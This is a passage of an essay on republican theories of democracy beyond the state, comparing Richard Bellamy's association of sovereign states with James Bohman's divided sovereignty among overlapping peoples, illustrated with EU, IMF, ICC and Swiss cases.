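National parliaments can already object to proposed EU laws. If a third of them complain that the member states could handle a matter themselves, they issue a "yellow card", and the European Commission, which drafts the laws, must reconsider. If a majority complain, they issue an "orange card", and if the Commission persists, the governments or the European Parliament can stop the proposal early. Parliaments issued three yellow cards between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew one of the proposals, on the right to strike, and went ahead with the other two.

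Bellamy wants parliaments to be able to propose laws as well as resist them. Under a scheme he devised with the political scientist Sandra Kröger, a third of the members in a quarter of the national parliaments (seven of the EU's 27) could send the European Commission a proposal. He keeps the thresholds low so that opposition parties can use the power, since governing parties have usually already agreed to existing EU policy. He also hopes the scheme would lead Europeans to argue more about what the EU should do. Mainstream parties avoid European questions for fear of helping parties that want to leave, so voters mostly hear arguments about whether the EU should exist.

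Following Scharpf again, he would also limit the EU's court by letting a large majority of governments override its rulings. A state that thought the judges had gone too far could then appeal to its fellow members. He expects them to be sympathetic but not gullible, because every government needs the others to keep their promises. This is riskier for weak states than he acknowledges. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, nobody could enforce the judgment, but it stood. Under Bellamy's rule, a small state that won against most of its partners could see them override the judgment.

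### May a state refuse to take part?

Bellamy holds that every state must help to secure basic human rights, prevent global environmental disaster and assist societies too poor to govern themselves. Beyond these duties, he wants how closely states cooperate to depend on their stake in a policy. But he thinks people reasonably disagree about how to meet their global duties, and that only a democratic process can settle such disagreements. A government that rejects a climate treaty will usually say that it objects to the method, not the duty. Allowing other states to overrule it would give them an authority over it that it never agreed to, but the duty has little force if they can't.

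Two contributors to a symposium on the book, in the *Critical Review of International Social and Political Philosophy*, found related tensions. Valentina Gentile observes that citizens of one country have no choice but to cooperate, while states can refuse, as Britain's departure from the EU showed, even if refusing is unattractive. She thinks Bellamy's wish to describe a world that could exist conflicts with his demand for non-domination. Gädeke (2022), in *How political is Republicanism?*, finds him torn between Kantian republicanism and the political realism of the philosopher Bernard Williams, which leaves his institutional proposal ambiguous. She wants him to lean towards Kant. That would give him a firmer reason to say states must join, but would also commit him to the kind of moral claim he hoped a fair procedure would make unnecessary.

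Bellamy calls Brexit "a moral and political wrong", committed by the British government and by those who voted for it. He can hold this view and still put fair procedures first because he distinguishes legitimacy from justice, so a people can use a fair procedure to make a bad decision.

### Equal votes and unequal power

Bellamy's association gives every state's representatives equal control of the common rules, but a veto is worth most to a state that can manage without a deal. In a standard bargaining model by the mathematician John Nash, each side gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds. Suppose two states, each with a veto, can earn a total of €100 million a year by cooperating. If talks fail, the stronger earns €40 million from other partners and the weaker earns nothing. The agreement adds €60 million, so the stronger ends up with €70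 million and the weaker with €30 million. If failure would also cost the weaker state €40 million, the stronger would get €90 million and the weaker €10 million.

The euro crisis looked much like the second case. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum. Eight days later their government accepted a similar programme, because its banks were closed and it had no other source of money. The German finance minister could point out that the Bundestag had to approve the loan. Putnam's theory predicts that a negotiator with a demanding parliament can hold out for more, provided the country can cope if the talks fail. Parliamentary control therefore strengthened Germany's position and did little for Greece's, although both governments were answering to their citizens as Bellamy requires.

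Bellamy objects to euro lenders making their help conditional on deep spending cuts. He proposes reducing the need for such help. Members of the euro would share the supervision and protection of banks, but each would control its own taxes and spending. A state that borrowed too much would restructure its debts instead of taking a bailout from its neighbours. A European monetary fund would provide emergency loans, and representatives of the national parliaments would oversee it.

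This is a sensible response, and with it Bellamy in effect concedes that equal votes are not enough. He protects weak states by reducing what they need from strong ones. But some of the dependence would only shift elsewhere, since a state that cannot turn to its neighbours must satisfy private lenders, who have no obligations to its voters.

### A Europe between two great powers

In the same symposium, Glyn Morgan, a political theorist at Syracuse University, doubts that a Europe of separate peoples is viable in a world dominated by the United States and China. He thinks that the EU already lacks the power to protect its political and economic interests, and that Bellamy's reforms would make it weaker.

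Recent history offers some support for this. In June 2017 Greece blocked an EU statement at the United Nations criticising China's human rights record. A Chinese state company had bought a majority of the port of Piraeus the year before. Whatever Greece's motive, an outside power that wants to silence the EU needs to win over only one of its 27 members when each has a veto. On trade, by contrast, the Commission negotiates for all the member states, they usually approve the result by majority, and foreign governments take the EU seriously.

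Vetoes explain only part of Europe's weakness. When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, EU governments were united in opposing this and forbade European companies to comply with the new American sanctions. The French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. A more centralised EU would have faced the same problem that summer, though over twenty years it might have built a financial system less dependent on the dollar.

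Bellamy replied to Morgan and four other critics together, some of whom thought he had conceded too much to political reality and others too little. He mostly keeps his position ("I stick to my guns") and maintains that a republican association of states is the most plausible way to achieve a global order without domination. Morgan could accept that claim and still worry about what happens to Europe in the meantime.

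Bellamy's case against Brexit suggests a fuller answer. He argues that a country that leaves the EU will be controlled by other states and organisations, and will try, mostly in vain, to control them in return. Even a loose association protects its members better than isolation does. But this argument compares the association only with isolation, whereas Morgan compares it with a more powerful union. To reject that union, Bellamy would have to rely on his argument that a central European government would dominate its peoples.

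Morgan's objection concerns freedom as well as Europe's interests. Europeans could meet both of Bellamy's conditions among themselves and still live under rules made in Washington or Beijing. To be free by his definition, they would need an association that includes every state with power over them. China could not join an association reserved for democracies, and the United States has little reason to share control equally with countries it can pressure one at a time. Until that changes, an association of weaker democracies functions as one of Pettit's blocs in its dealings with outside states, and it has to be able to act quickly and together.

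### What ministers agree in private

A parliament can control only what it knows about. During the euro crisis, the most important decisions came from the Eurogroup, the monthly meeting of the euro countries' finance ministers, which a European commissioner and the president of the European Central Bank also attend. Bellamy complains that this meeting is informal and that neither national parliaments nor the European Parliament can scrutinise it properly. The courts have not held it to account either. In 2020, the EU's highest court ruled that people who had lost money in the 2013 rescue of Cyprus's banks could not sue the Eurogroup for damages, because it is not an EU institution.

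The legal scholar Stéphanie Hennette, the economist Thomas Piketty and two colleagues have proposed an assembly to oversee the euro's rescue fund, with 320 members from national parliaments and 80 from the European Parliament. Bellamy likes the idea but fears it would impose uniform policies on very different economies, so he would confine the assembly to banking and emergency loans. Bellamy and Weale also want parliaments to supervise their own ministers more closely. They mention the office that Spain's parliament set up to check how the government carries out the budget.

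These reforms would work best where ministers need money or a new law, because they must then go back to parliament. Even then, parliament usually sees a finished package that 26 other governments have already accepted, and the minister's own party has the votes to pass it. The reforms would have the least effect on promises that need neither money nor legislation. In October 1962 President Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union that he would remove American missiles from Turkey, as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. Neither Congress nor the Turkish government knew. The deal fails both of Bellamy's conditions, yet it may have helped prevent a nuclear war, and Kennedy might not have been able to make it in public.

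A small committee sworn to secrecy could have heard about the promise at the time and objected before the missiles left. But voters could not have judged the committee, since the promise stayed secret for years. Such a committee is probably the most parliamentary control possible in these cases, and governments negotiating over advanced AI would have similar reasons to keep information from their parliaments.

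## Bohman's case for dividing sovereignty among overlapping peoples

Bellamy wants parliaments to control the ministers who bargain abroad more closely. Bohman thinks this would leave most of the problem unsolved. However watchful a national parliament is, only its own voters can remove it, and it can overrule the smaller peoples inside its borders. In *Democracy across Borders* (2007), Bohman rejects sovereignty, the idea that one people should have the last word on everything within a territory. He would divide authority among many peoples (demoi) whose memberships overlap.

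Republicans have long sought to separate lawmakers, ministers and judges so that nobody in government holds all its power. Bohman (2007), in *Institutional reform and democratic legitimacy*, applies the same reasoning to the sovereign state and would divide its monopolies among institutions at several levels.

### Agents who end up in charge

Bohman starts with the way states delegate problems that cross borders, as a client delegates a case to a lawyer. People hire agents for work they cannot easily do or check themselves, so the agent soon knows more about the job than the client. Bohman (2007), in *Democratizing the Transnational Polity*, warns of a "reversal of control", in which the agent ends up setting the terms. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn described the problem in 1930. When bankers and other business agents gained control over their clients, the clients were too scattered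 to organise, and lawmakers had to step in for them.

International delegation adds more steps between voters and the officials who act on their behalf. Zambia's voters elect a government, which helps choose an executive director at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). That director represents a dozen or more countries and sits on a board of about 25 that oversees the staff. When Zambia needs a loan, the staff negotiate the conditions with its ministers, even though the staff formally work for all members, including Zambia.

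Bohman objects that people affected by the IMF and the World Bank have no way to influence which issues these bodies consider. This is slightly overstated for the World Bank, which since the 1990s has had an inspection panel that hears complaints from people harmed by its projects. But the panel examines only whether staff followed the bank's policies. Villagers can use it to complain that a dam project broke the bank's resettlement rules, but not to propose different rules.

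Bellamy would strengthen each link in this chain, which would make agents easier to control but would not address unequal power among their principals. Votes at the IMF depend mainly on financial contributions. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions require 85 percent, so it can block them alone. It would keep this veto even if Congress controlled the American director perfectly, so Zambians would be no freer.

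### How democracies dominate outsiders and their own cities

Elections give people control over a government only if they can vote in them. In 1766 the British Parliament declared that it could make laws for the American colonies "in all cases whatsoever", although the colonists elected none of its members. In *Introducing democracy across borders*, Bohman draws on eighteenth-century republicans such as Richard Price and Denis Diderot, who opposed empires like this and wanted federations that spread power out. As he reads them, they also thought empire threatened freedom at home, because the government needed ever more coercive power to hold its colonies and so escaped republican checks.

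Bohman finds the same pattern today among immigrants who live under a democracy's laws without a vote. He also finds it inside democracies, as with American cities, which have their powers only by permission of larger units. In February 2016, for instance, the city council of Birmingham, Alabama, introduced a minimum wage of $10.10 an hour. Within days the state legislature cancelled it by law.

Cities also depend on their suburbs, which can make decisions without considering the effects on the city. Bohman mentions school funding, which in the United States comes partly from local property taxes. Suppose a suburb has $500,000 of taxable property for each schoolchild and the city next door has $200,000. A 1 percent tax raises $5,000 per child in the suburb but only $2,000 in the city, which would need a 2.5 percent tax to raise as much. City officials therefore try to attract developers whose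 buildings would raise property values, and the developers can ask for favours in return. State aid narrows such gaps, but the state decides how much to give.

Bohman's *demoi problem* is that some units of a democracy dominate others, and democracies dominate one another. The cities are a weaker example than the colonies, because Birmingham's residents can vote in Alabama's elections, while the colonists couldn't vote in Britain's. If Birmingham's residents won about as often as other Alabamians, they could put a loss down to what Pettit calls tough luck. Their complaint is strong only if they are a lasting minority, or if the rest of the state decides a matter that is mainly their own business.

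### Why a larger people does not settle it

One remedy is to give cities more power. Bohman thinks this is at best a partial solution, because the suburbs would still be free to ignore the city. Another remedy is to combine city and suburbs into one region that votes together. Pennsylvania tried something similar in 1906, when it held a vote on merging Allegheny City into Pittsburgh, its larger neighbour. Most of Allegheny's voters voted against it, but the state counted the two cities' votes together, and Pittsburgh's majority was large enough to approve the merger. The Supreme Court upheld it the next year.

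Bohman expects the problem to return after the merger. A combined people can settle a dispute between two smaller ones, but somebody must first decide that it is the right people to do so. Deciding this by vote would be circular, since the result depends on whose votes count. The new region's decisions also affect its neighbours, and it can outvote smaller communities inside it. One could create a still larger people to deal with the neighbours and give new powers to the smaller communities, but each of these would again have neighbours or minorities. Bohman concludes that this regress, both upwards and downwards, has no stopping point that is democratic and not arbitrary.

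Enlarging a people until it included all humanity would leave it no neighbours to dominate. The British political theorist David Held proposed something like this, a global framework of democratic law to which regional, national and local authorities would all be subordinate. Bohman replies that somebody would have to spell out the rights and duties in the framework. It would seem undemocratic if judges did this, while a world parliament would be one more elected body, with no special claim to overrule the others.

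Including everyone in the electorate stops the regress only upwards, because a world majority could still outvote any smaller people on its own affairs. A defender of Held could reply that a parliament elected by everyone has the strongest possible claim to authority. But the vote in Pittsburgh also included everyone in both cities, and Allegheny still did not accept the result.

The argument still proves less than Bohman wants. Even if there is no natural stopping point, some places to stop may be better than others, just as eighteen is a better voting age than four although neither is natural. Bellamy chooses by looking for a group whose members have a broadly equal stake in their decisions taken together. Bohman needs the further claim that, wherever we stop, a people with final authority will dominate somebody. He therefore gives up the search for the right people and asks how several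 peoples, none of them sovereign, could make their relations with each other democratic.

### One person, several peoples

In Pettit's scheme, people along a polluted river that crosses borders would act through their separate governments. But in the 1970s a Dutch plant nursery that watered its plants from the Rhine itself sued over the salt that French potash mines in Alsace were discharging into the river. In 1976 the highest court of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, ruled that the nursery could sue either in France, where the salt entered the water, or in the Netherlands, where it did the damage.

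The case shows one part of Bohman's design, in which people can bring a claim in more than one forum. Each person also belongs to several demoi, and institutions at different levels share some powers, so a person who gets no hearing at one level can try another. Bohman wants the levels to add to what citizens can do, whereas in Birmingham the powers of the higher level cancel those of the lower.

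The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, shows how repeating powers across institutions can help. In 2001 the United Nations Security Council put him on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the EU froze his assets. No United Nations court could hear his case, but the EU's highest court did, even though he was not an EU citizen. In 2008 it annulled the freeze as it applied to him because he had never had a proper chance to answer the evidence. The ruling put pressure on the Security Council to change its own procedure. The next year the Council created the post of ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to be taken off the list, and in 2012 it removed Kadi.

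Kadi and the nursery could challenge what others had done to them, but Bohman also wants citizens to be able to put new items on institutions' agendas, a power he treats as the minimum of freedom. He borrows the idea of a *quasi-open agenda* from the American political scientist Robert Dahl. No single unit fully controls what it has to discuss, because people can use their membership of one demos to raise a question in another. The nursery could claim damages from the mines, but governments negotiated the limits on salt in the Rhine. With a quasi-open agenda, growers and residents along the river could have brought those limits up for public decision in every country the Rhine passes through.

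Bohman would keep powers at the lowest possible level and move them higher only where that gives citizens more control. His model for combining common aims with local variety is the EU's *open method of coordination*. Governments agree on goals in areas such as employment, each country pursues them in its own way, and committees compare the results. Bohman expects this to make policies more varied, since countries need not copy one another. He admits that the committees are only half public and deal mainly with officials and experts. So far, the method shows how countries can coordinate without a uniform law, but not how ordinary citizens would take part.

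Bohman mistakenly treats the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg as part of the EU in both *Introducing democracy across borders* and *Institutional reform and democratic legitimacy*. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation whose members include Britain, Turkey and Switzerland. The EU has its own court in Luxembourg.

The mistake affects the argument, because Bohman says that people can claim human rights against both their own state and the EU as a whole. When he wrote, they could take a member state to the Strasbourg court but not the EU, which had not joined the human rights convention. They could challenge EU laws directly at the Luxembourg court only under narrow conditions. Citizens therefore had less recourse against the EU than he thought. But the correction also helps him, because it means a French citizen can rely on two European legal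 orders, run by different organisations, with neither above the other. That is closer to divided sovereignty than a single EU system with a human rights court at the top.

More forums do not always help the weaker side. In 2003 a Finnish ferry company, Viking Line, planned to put one of its ships under the Estonian flag to pay lower wages, and the Finnish seamen's union threatened to strike. The company sued in London, where the international federation supporting the union had its headquarters. The case went to the EU's court, which held in 2007 that such a strike restricted the company's freedom to set up business in another member state, and that the union would have to justify it. Bohman's design gives every citizen the same choice of forums, but a company with lawyers in three countries can use that choice better than a sailor can.

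### Humanity as a legal status

A demos protects only its own members. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, who was stateless for years after she fled Nazi Germany, saw that people lost practically every right once no state counted them as its own. She concluded that the most basic right is a "right to have rights". Bohman wants everyone to have that right as a member of humanity. This membership would be a legal status, with institutions where people can make claims against those who violate their human rights. His example is the International Criminal Court.

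The Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, are the kind of people Bohman has in mind. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law left most of them stateless, and in 2017 its army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. Although Myanmar has never joined the International Criminal Court, the court's judges authorised an investigation in 2019. They reasoned that a deportation is complete only when people cross the border, so part of the crime had happened in Bangladesh, which is a member.

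This protects people whom no state claimed, but the protection is weaker than what Bohman describes. Victims can send the prosecutor information and take part in a trial, but only the prosecutor, a member state or the Security Council can start a case. The Rohingya also had a case only because they had fled to a member state, so their status as human beings still depended on which governments had joined the court. If they had all gone to India, which has not joined, the judges could not have used the same reasoning.

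### Who weighs the combined effects

In *A Republican Europe of States*, Bellamy argues that anyone who moves democracy beyond the state faces a dilemma. A supranational democracy could make decisions for everyone together, but it would impose common rules on peoples who have built different economies and welfare systems. A transnational scheme like Bohman's allows more variety but divides decisions among many bodies. Each body deals with its own subject, and nobody considers the decisions' combined effect or takes responsibility for it.

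Bellamy (2013), in *'An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe'*, gives examples that suggest how this could happen. In one case, German parents wanted tax relief for fees at a private school in Scotland, since Germany gave relief for fees at some German private schools. The EU's court ruled in 2007 that Germany could not refuse simply because the school was in another member state. The court's adviser had said that the lost tax revenue was not an overriding public interest. Bellamy objects that parliaments have to consider lost revenue when they set a budget, and that citizens pay for public services partly because others do too.

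Another case arose in Sweden, which has no legal minimum wage because unions negotiate pay and can use strikes and blockades to make employers sign agreements. In 2004 a Latvian company, Laval, sent its own builders to work on a school near Stockholm and refused to sign the Swedish agreement, so the unions blockaded the site. The EU's court ruled in 2007 that the blockade broke EU rules on the freedom to provide services. To comply, Sweden restricted industrial action against foreign employers. In 2013 another European body, the Council of Europe's committee on social rights, found that these restrictions violated workers' rights.

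Bellamy criticizes the EU's court for acting as if Europe were one people, so the Laval ruling mainly supports his complaint about supranational uniformity. The later conflict between the two European bodies illustrates his worry about scattered decisions, because neither was responsible for Swedish wage bargaining as a whole. In 2018, EU governments and the European Parliament revised the law on workers sent abroad to entitle them to the pay that binding local rules require. This was the kind of general decision Bellamy wants, but it came eleven years after the ruling.

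Bohman has a good reply, though he does not put it quite this way. Sovereign states also divide decisions, by territory instead of by subject. Each government can weigh how its energy policy affects its own voters while nobody weighs how all the policies together affect the climate. Federations such as the United States also divide final authority between levels of government, and few people think this alone makes them undemocratic. The important question is which effects decision-makers overlook, and in a world of sovereign states they tend to overlook effects on foreigners.

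Bellamy also says that transnational schemes make states redundant. This seems to misdescribe Bohman, who still counts states among the demoi and expects them to keep doing much of the work of governing, though without a claim to final authority. Bellamy could answer that a state needs final authority to do its most useful job, weighing public goods against each other. But German states and Swiss cantons do this in their budgets every year without being sovereign.

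A narrower version of his objection is still important. Somebody has to choose between a hospital, a railway and a tax cut, and a river commission or a human rights court cannot do it. To work, Bohman's scheme needs some demoi with general powers and the money to use them. In Europe these are still mainly the states. The EU's budget is about 1 percent of its members' combined income, while their governments spend nearly half of that income. For the foreseeable future, then, states would need a much larger role than other demoi. Bohman could accept this in practice, but it would bring him closer to Bellamy than his theory suggests.

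### The transnational and the international

In a 2010 symposium on Bohman's book *Democracy Across Borders* in the journal *Ethics & Global Politics*, R.B.J. Walker argued that there is no separate transnational space for Bohman to democratise. In his view, modern politics divides the world into states and the relations between them, so going beyond the state means entering the international. Bohman's proposal would then be another version of the international under a new name.

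Bohman answered that Walker had used a definition to settle whether there are important institutions that are neither national nor international, which is a question of fact. He thinks the EU is such an institution. It has its own citizenship, recognises regions as well as states, and gives people rights against their own governments.

The early history of EU law supports Bohman. In 1962 a Dutch importer complained that the Netherlands had raised a tariff in breach of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. The Dutch and Belgian governments, which had both signed the treaty, denied that a private firm could rely on it in this way, but the Community's court ruled in 1963 that the firm could. A treaty made by states thus created legal relations between states and private firms as well as among the states themselves.

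Britain's departure from the EU supports Walker. One British woman had lived in France since 1984 and had voted in her town's elections as an EU citizen. After Britain left in 2020, the town struck her off the electoral roll. She could not vote in Britain either, because British law at the time denied the vote to people who had lived abroad for more than fifteen years. The EU's court ruled in 2022 that Britons without another EU nationality, including her, had lost their EU citizenship. People hold that citizenship only through a member state, so Britain's decision to leave took away the only votes she had.

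Neither case settles what the EU is, but together they suggest a more useful test than the label: whether a government can remove a transnational right by leaving a treaty. If it can, the right still gives people some independence from their government, as the Dutch importer found, but it cannot give them non-domination.

### Why stop short of a world state?

If governments can take transnational rights away, one might want an authority that could stop them. Buckinx (2009), reviewing *Democracy Across Borders*, finds it puzzling that Bohman does not favour a world state. Most republicans have a reason to resist one because they regard their own state as the special guarantor of its citizens' freedom, but Bohman gives states no such standing. His reluctance seems to come from the lack of a single global people. Buckinx points out that a world state would not need one, since Belgium and Switzerland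 each contain several peoples.

Belgium is a good example of how small peoples in a multinational state can keep a good deal of power, though this may frustrate everyone else. In October 2016, the parliament of its French-speaking region, Wallonia, held up a trade agreement between the EU and Canada for about two weeks, until it won assurances on matters such as farming and the courts for foreign investors. Wallonia has about 3.6 million people, and the EU then had about 510 million.

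Buckinx also argues that Bohman's federation runs many of the same risks as a world state. Global officials could escape control in either, and Bohman's remedy, stronger membership rights for citizens, would work in both. In a federation, strong units may also dominate weak ones. Bohman concedes that freedom requires some global institutions, but Buckinx thinks that he relies too much on public debate across borders, especially on the internet, and that only political institutions can dependably enforce human rights.

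Bohman's strongest answer is that someone at the top of a world state would have to decide which matters each people controls. Wallonia gets its power from Belgium's constitution, so the authorities who can amend the constitution could reduce that power. In a world state, the losing side would have no other country to move to and no outside court to appeal to. Enlightenment cosmopolitans feared a world state for a similar reason and called it universal monarchy. Bohman thinks strong connections among peoples and institutions could hold a system of demoi together without a central authority above them.

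Russia severely tested such connections. It joined the Council of Europe in 1996, and for more than two decades Russians won thousands of judgments against their government in Strasbourg. The government often paid compensation, but it was much slower to change the laws and practices that the judges had condemned. The Council expelled Russia after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia then refused to carry out new judgments, and its people lost the right to bring complaints about anything that happened after September 2022.

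Buckinx could fairly say that Bohman's network failed the Russians when they most needed it. But to enforce those judgments against the Russian government's will, a world state would have had to be strong enough to coerce a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Everyone else would then live under the same power, with no state or alliance strong enough to resist it.

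## The power to start deliberation as the minimum of freedom

People who can only answer questions that others raise are not free, even if they belong to several peoples. Bohman therefore sets a threshold of freedom, the *democratic minimum*, which is what citizens need "to form and change the terms of their common life" without being dominated. Above all, they need the power to start public deliberation, which means raising a question that others then have to consider.

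### Why answering is not enough

In the 1830s the US House of Representatives set aside every petition about slavery without discussing it. In February 1837 John Quincy Adams, a former president who opposed this practice, asked the speaker about a petition that seemed to come from twenty-two slaves. During the days of uproar that followed, Adams revealed that the petitioners wanted Congress to leave slavery alone. The House still resolved by 162 votes to 18 that slaves had no right to petition, with members who agreed with the petition voting for the resolution.

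Bohman's minimum of freedom, the power to start deliberation, distinguishes a citizen from a slave. In *Introducing democracy across borders*, he argues that even the slave of a kind master "may only respond to the initiatives of others". He takes the idea from Arendt, who called beginning something new the supreme human capacity and thought that in politics it was the same as freedom.

Citizens who have this minimum of freedom can put an item on an open agenda. They can also start deliberation about the basic rules, including the rules on who decides what. Switzerland gives its citizens a strong version of this second power, since 100,000 voters can force a national vote on changing the constitution by signing a proposal within eighteen months.

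An agenda is not open if rulers decide in advance what counts as a reason. Rawls described a "decent" hierarchical society whose government consults every group before it acts. Bohman objects that such a government might listen only to arguments that fit one interpretation of one religion. Its subjects could speak at length and still have no way to question that framework.

A people can have the power to start deliberation and still act unjustly, as Bohman acknowledges. In 2009 Swiss voters used their power of initiative to ban new minarets, with 57.5 percent in favour. Most of the country's Muslims were not Swiss citizens and could not vote.

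Bohman sets the threshold this low because of a puzzle he describes in *The Democratic Minimum* (2005). Democracy seems able to promote justice only if it is already just, so people with unjust institutions appear to have no democratic way to improve them. But if they can start deliberation, they have a way to start improving them.

### From raising an issue to deciding it

Members of a public have *communicative freedom* when each accepts that the others may address her and expect a response. This freedom becomes *communicative power* when an institution gives them a role in its decisions. Bohman describes several stages in which people raise an issue among themselves, get it onto an institution's agenda, and finally gain a status that lets them influence the decision.

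Since 2012, a million EU citizens from at least a quarter of the member states have been able to ask the European Commission to propose a law. The first campaign to qualify collected more than 1.6 million valid signatures for a human right to water. The Commission had to give the organisers a hearing and a reply, but it did not have to propose anything. In 2018 it did propose new rules on drinking water. These became law two years later and required governments to improve access for people who lacked it, but they did not create the right that the campaign had asked for.

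The signatories raised an issue across borders and got it onto an agenda that the Commission still controlled. They had no special say in the final law, although they could vote for the European Parliament and the national governments that passed it. Bohman regards European citizenship, with its own rights and powers, as the most significant sign of democratic progress beyond the state. In this case, it let people complete the first stage and part of the second.

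The term "communicative power" comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*, Flynn explains that Habermas intends this power to counter the power of money and of administrators, but finds a crucial ambiguity in how he uses the term. Bohman's stages at least make it easier to ask how much power a given public has. In *Democratising the global order* (2010), Bohman treats both the freedom and the power as necessary for democratisation.

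### Powers to create and change duties

Bohman says citizens need *normative powers*, the powers to create and change rights and duties. People use them when they sign a contract or vote out a government.

Dominators can also have normative powers. A mugger can take your wallet but cannot make you owe it to him, whereas a colonial official who decrees a tax on every hut claims to make people owe it. The American philosopher Henry Richardson criticised Pettit for defining domination without reference to such powers, and Bohman follows him. On Bohman's account, an official dominates people when he changes their duties and they have no recourse and no effective way to influence the change. This can be so even if he is rational and impartial, publishes his rules and acts for the common good.

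This fits officials well but companies less well. The corporation in Pettit's example, which wins a tax cut by threatening to move its factories, imposes no duty on anyone. In the 2010 symposium on Bohman's book, the political theorist Mark Warren called the focus on normative powers too restrictive, since people also resist domination by obstructing things. Bohman agreed that people need other powers too. He also said that domination includes arbitrary interference in people's lives through unequal labour contracts, which brings him back towards Pettit's broader definition.

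### Rulers who serve people well

In the 1970s the British governor of Hong Kong built public housing on a huge scale and set up an independent commission against corruption. He answered to the government in London, which could remove him. Residents benefited a great deal, but they had no elected member in their legislature until 1985.

Bohman directly criticizes Pettit over cases like this. He objects to Pettit's older definition, by which power does not dominate people if it has to track their interests. The philosopher Allen Buchanan similarly made accountability the test of a minimally democratic institution. In a note to *Introducing democracy across borders*, Bohman replies that both standards are too weak, because an institution could meet them and still dominate people who cannot initiate claims.

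The criticism is right about that definition, but Pettit now asks who controls power, so he would agree that the governor dominated Hong Kong. The remaining dispute is whether people can control a government without being able to set its agenda.

In Pettit's account, citizens control laws both as authors who vote and as editors who object. Bohman thinks that a right to object, like a right to a hearing, leaves it to others to start deliberation.

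Bohman's point is strongest where there is no decision to object to. For most of the twentieth century, people in wheelchairs could not get into many public buildings, though few legislatures had ever voted to keep them out. Pettit's tough-luck test judges public decisions, so it is hard to apply when the matter has never come up. Pettit could answer that voting, suing and protesting also raise new questions, as disabled people's protests did. If so, he accepts much of what Bohman wants, but he would have to count exclusion from the agenda as a failure of control in its own right.

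### The hope for publics on the internet

People who want to start a debate across borders need somewhere to hold it. National newspapers and broadcasters once gave each country a single large audience, and Habermas worried that the internet would break such audiences into isolated groups. Bohman was more hopeful in 2007, because authority over global affairs was already scattered among many agencies and he thought a scattered public might be well placed to challenge it. He imagined "a public of publics", in which many overlapping discussions influence one another without merging.

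Bohman could cite an early success, the campaign against the Multilateral Agreement on Investment. Rich countries were negotiating this treaty, which would have let foreign investors sue governments. In 1997 campaigners put a leaked draft online, and groups in many countries organised against it. France withdrew from the talks in October 1998, and they soon collapsed. Bohman credits publicity for the collapse, which seems right, but the campaign also needed a government that could leave the talks.

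Bohman did not think that online publics would be enough. He wrote that publics which challenge authority "do not rule", and that they need institutions in which their members are citizens with rights. He also did not want non-governmental organisations to stand in for them, since small groups often depend on richer ones for money, and powerful agencies can choose which groups to consult. Fraser similarly notes, in *On the Legitimacy and Efficacy of Public Opinion in a Post-Westphalian World*, that theorists developed the idea of a public sphere as part of a theory of democracy, so one has to ask who takes part as an equal and which authority has to listen, as well as whether messages cross borders.

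Bohman paid less attention to who would own the new online meeting places. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week because of a planned law that would make it pay publishers. It also took down pages belonging to charities, health departments and fire services. Australians still had other ways to communicate, but those who relied on Facebook learned that they could speak there only with the company's permission. By republican standards, such permission is a poor basis for the freedom to start deliberation.

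### Lafont's case for votes

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, another contributor to the symposium, agrees with Bohman that democratic citizens must be able to shape the agenda, but she denies that this power is the basic measure of their standing. She argues that somebody still has to decide when deliberation ends, and that citizens who never have the final say on anything live under laws that others make.

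She also thinks Bohman makes political rights look more universal than they can be. Everyone in the world could have the right to start a discussion about salt in the Rhine, but a vote on the salt limit needs an electorate. Someone must decide whether it includes all Germans or only those who live near the river. Bohman divided authority among many peoples partly to avoid this question, but any of them that holds a vote must still answer it.

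Lafont's third point is that officials listen to European public opinion partly because Europeans can vote governments out. Without that power, the distinction Bohman insists on between deliberation and mere consultation disappears.

The Iraq war offers some support for her. On 15 February 2003, millions of people marched against the coming invasion in hundreds of cities worldwide. Two weeks later, the Turkish parliament narrowly failed to approve an American plan to attack from Turkey. Its members had to face Turkish voters, who overwhelmingly opposed the war, while most of the marchers could not vote anyone in Washington out of office. But having that power did not guarantee success, since the British parliament approved the war a month after perhaps a million people had marched in London.

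### Voting on a despot's list

In reply, Bohman imagines an enlightened despot who lets the people vote, but only for candidates the despot has selected. Bohman compares this to Soviet elections. The people have a status in the decision, as Lafont demands, but they do not rule themselves because they cannot change the agenda.

China proposed something close to Bohman's example for Hong Kong in 2014. Every eligible voter could have voted for the city's leader, but only from two or three candidates who each had the support of more than half of a 1,200-member nominating committee. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days, and the city's legislature rejected the plan the next year.

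He concludes from the example that voting of this kind is "not even necessary for democracy", but a country that has voting without democracy shows only that voting is not *sufficient*. To show that it is unnecessary, he would need a democracy without it. Quaker meetings come close, since they decide without counting votes, by waiting until members broadly agree. But everyone present still has a part in the decision. That would satisfy Lafont, who asks for some popular control over outcomes and allows that there may be better ways to get it than general elections.

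The example also leaves open whether the power to start deliberation is enough for freedom. Suppose the despot lets anyone raise any question, has every proposal debated for a month, and then does as he pleases. His subjects can start deliberation but have no control over what he decides, and they seem no freer than the voters with the list.

Swiss women were once in a similar position. In 1929 they and their male supporters petitioned the government for women's suffrage with about 249,000 signatures. The question reached the national ballot in 1959, when only men could vote, and two-thirds voted no. Women won the federal vote in 1971, when men again decided the question. For more than forty years women had been able to raise the issue, and they eventually got it onto the national ballot, but until 1971 their political status still depended on what men were willing to grant.

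Bohman could use this history to support his view. He says that Lafont confuses democracy with *democratisation*, the process by which people become able to rule themselves. He thinks people achieve a status in decisions by using their freedom to begin deliberation. Swiss women could not vote for their own enfranchisement, so they had to start by arguing for it.

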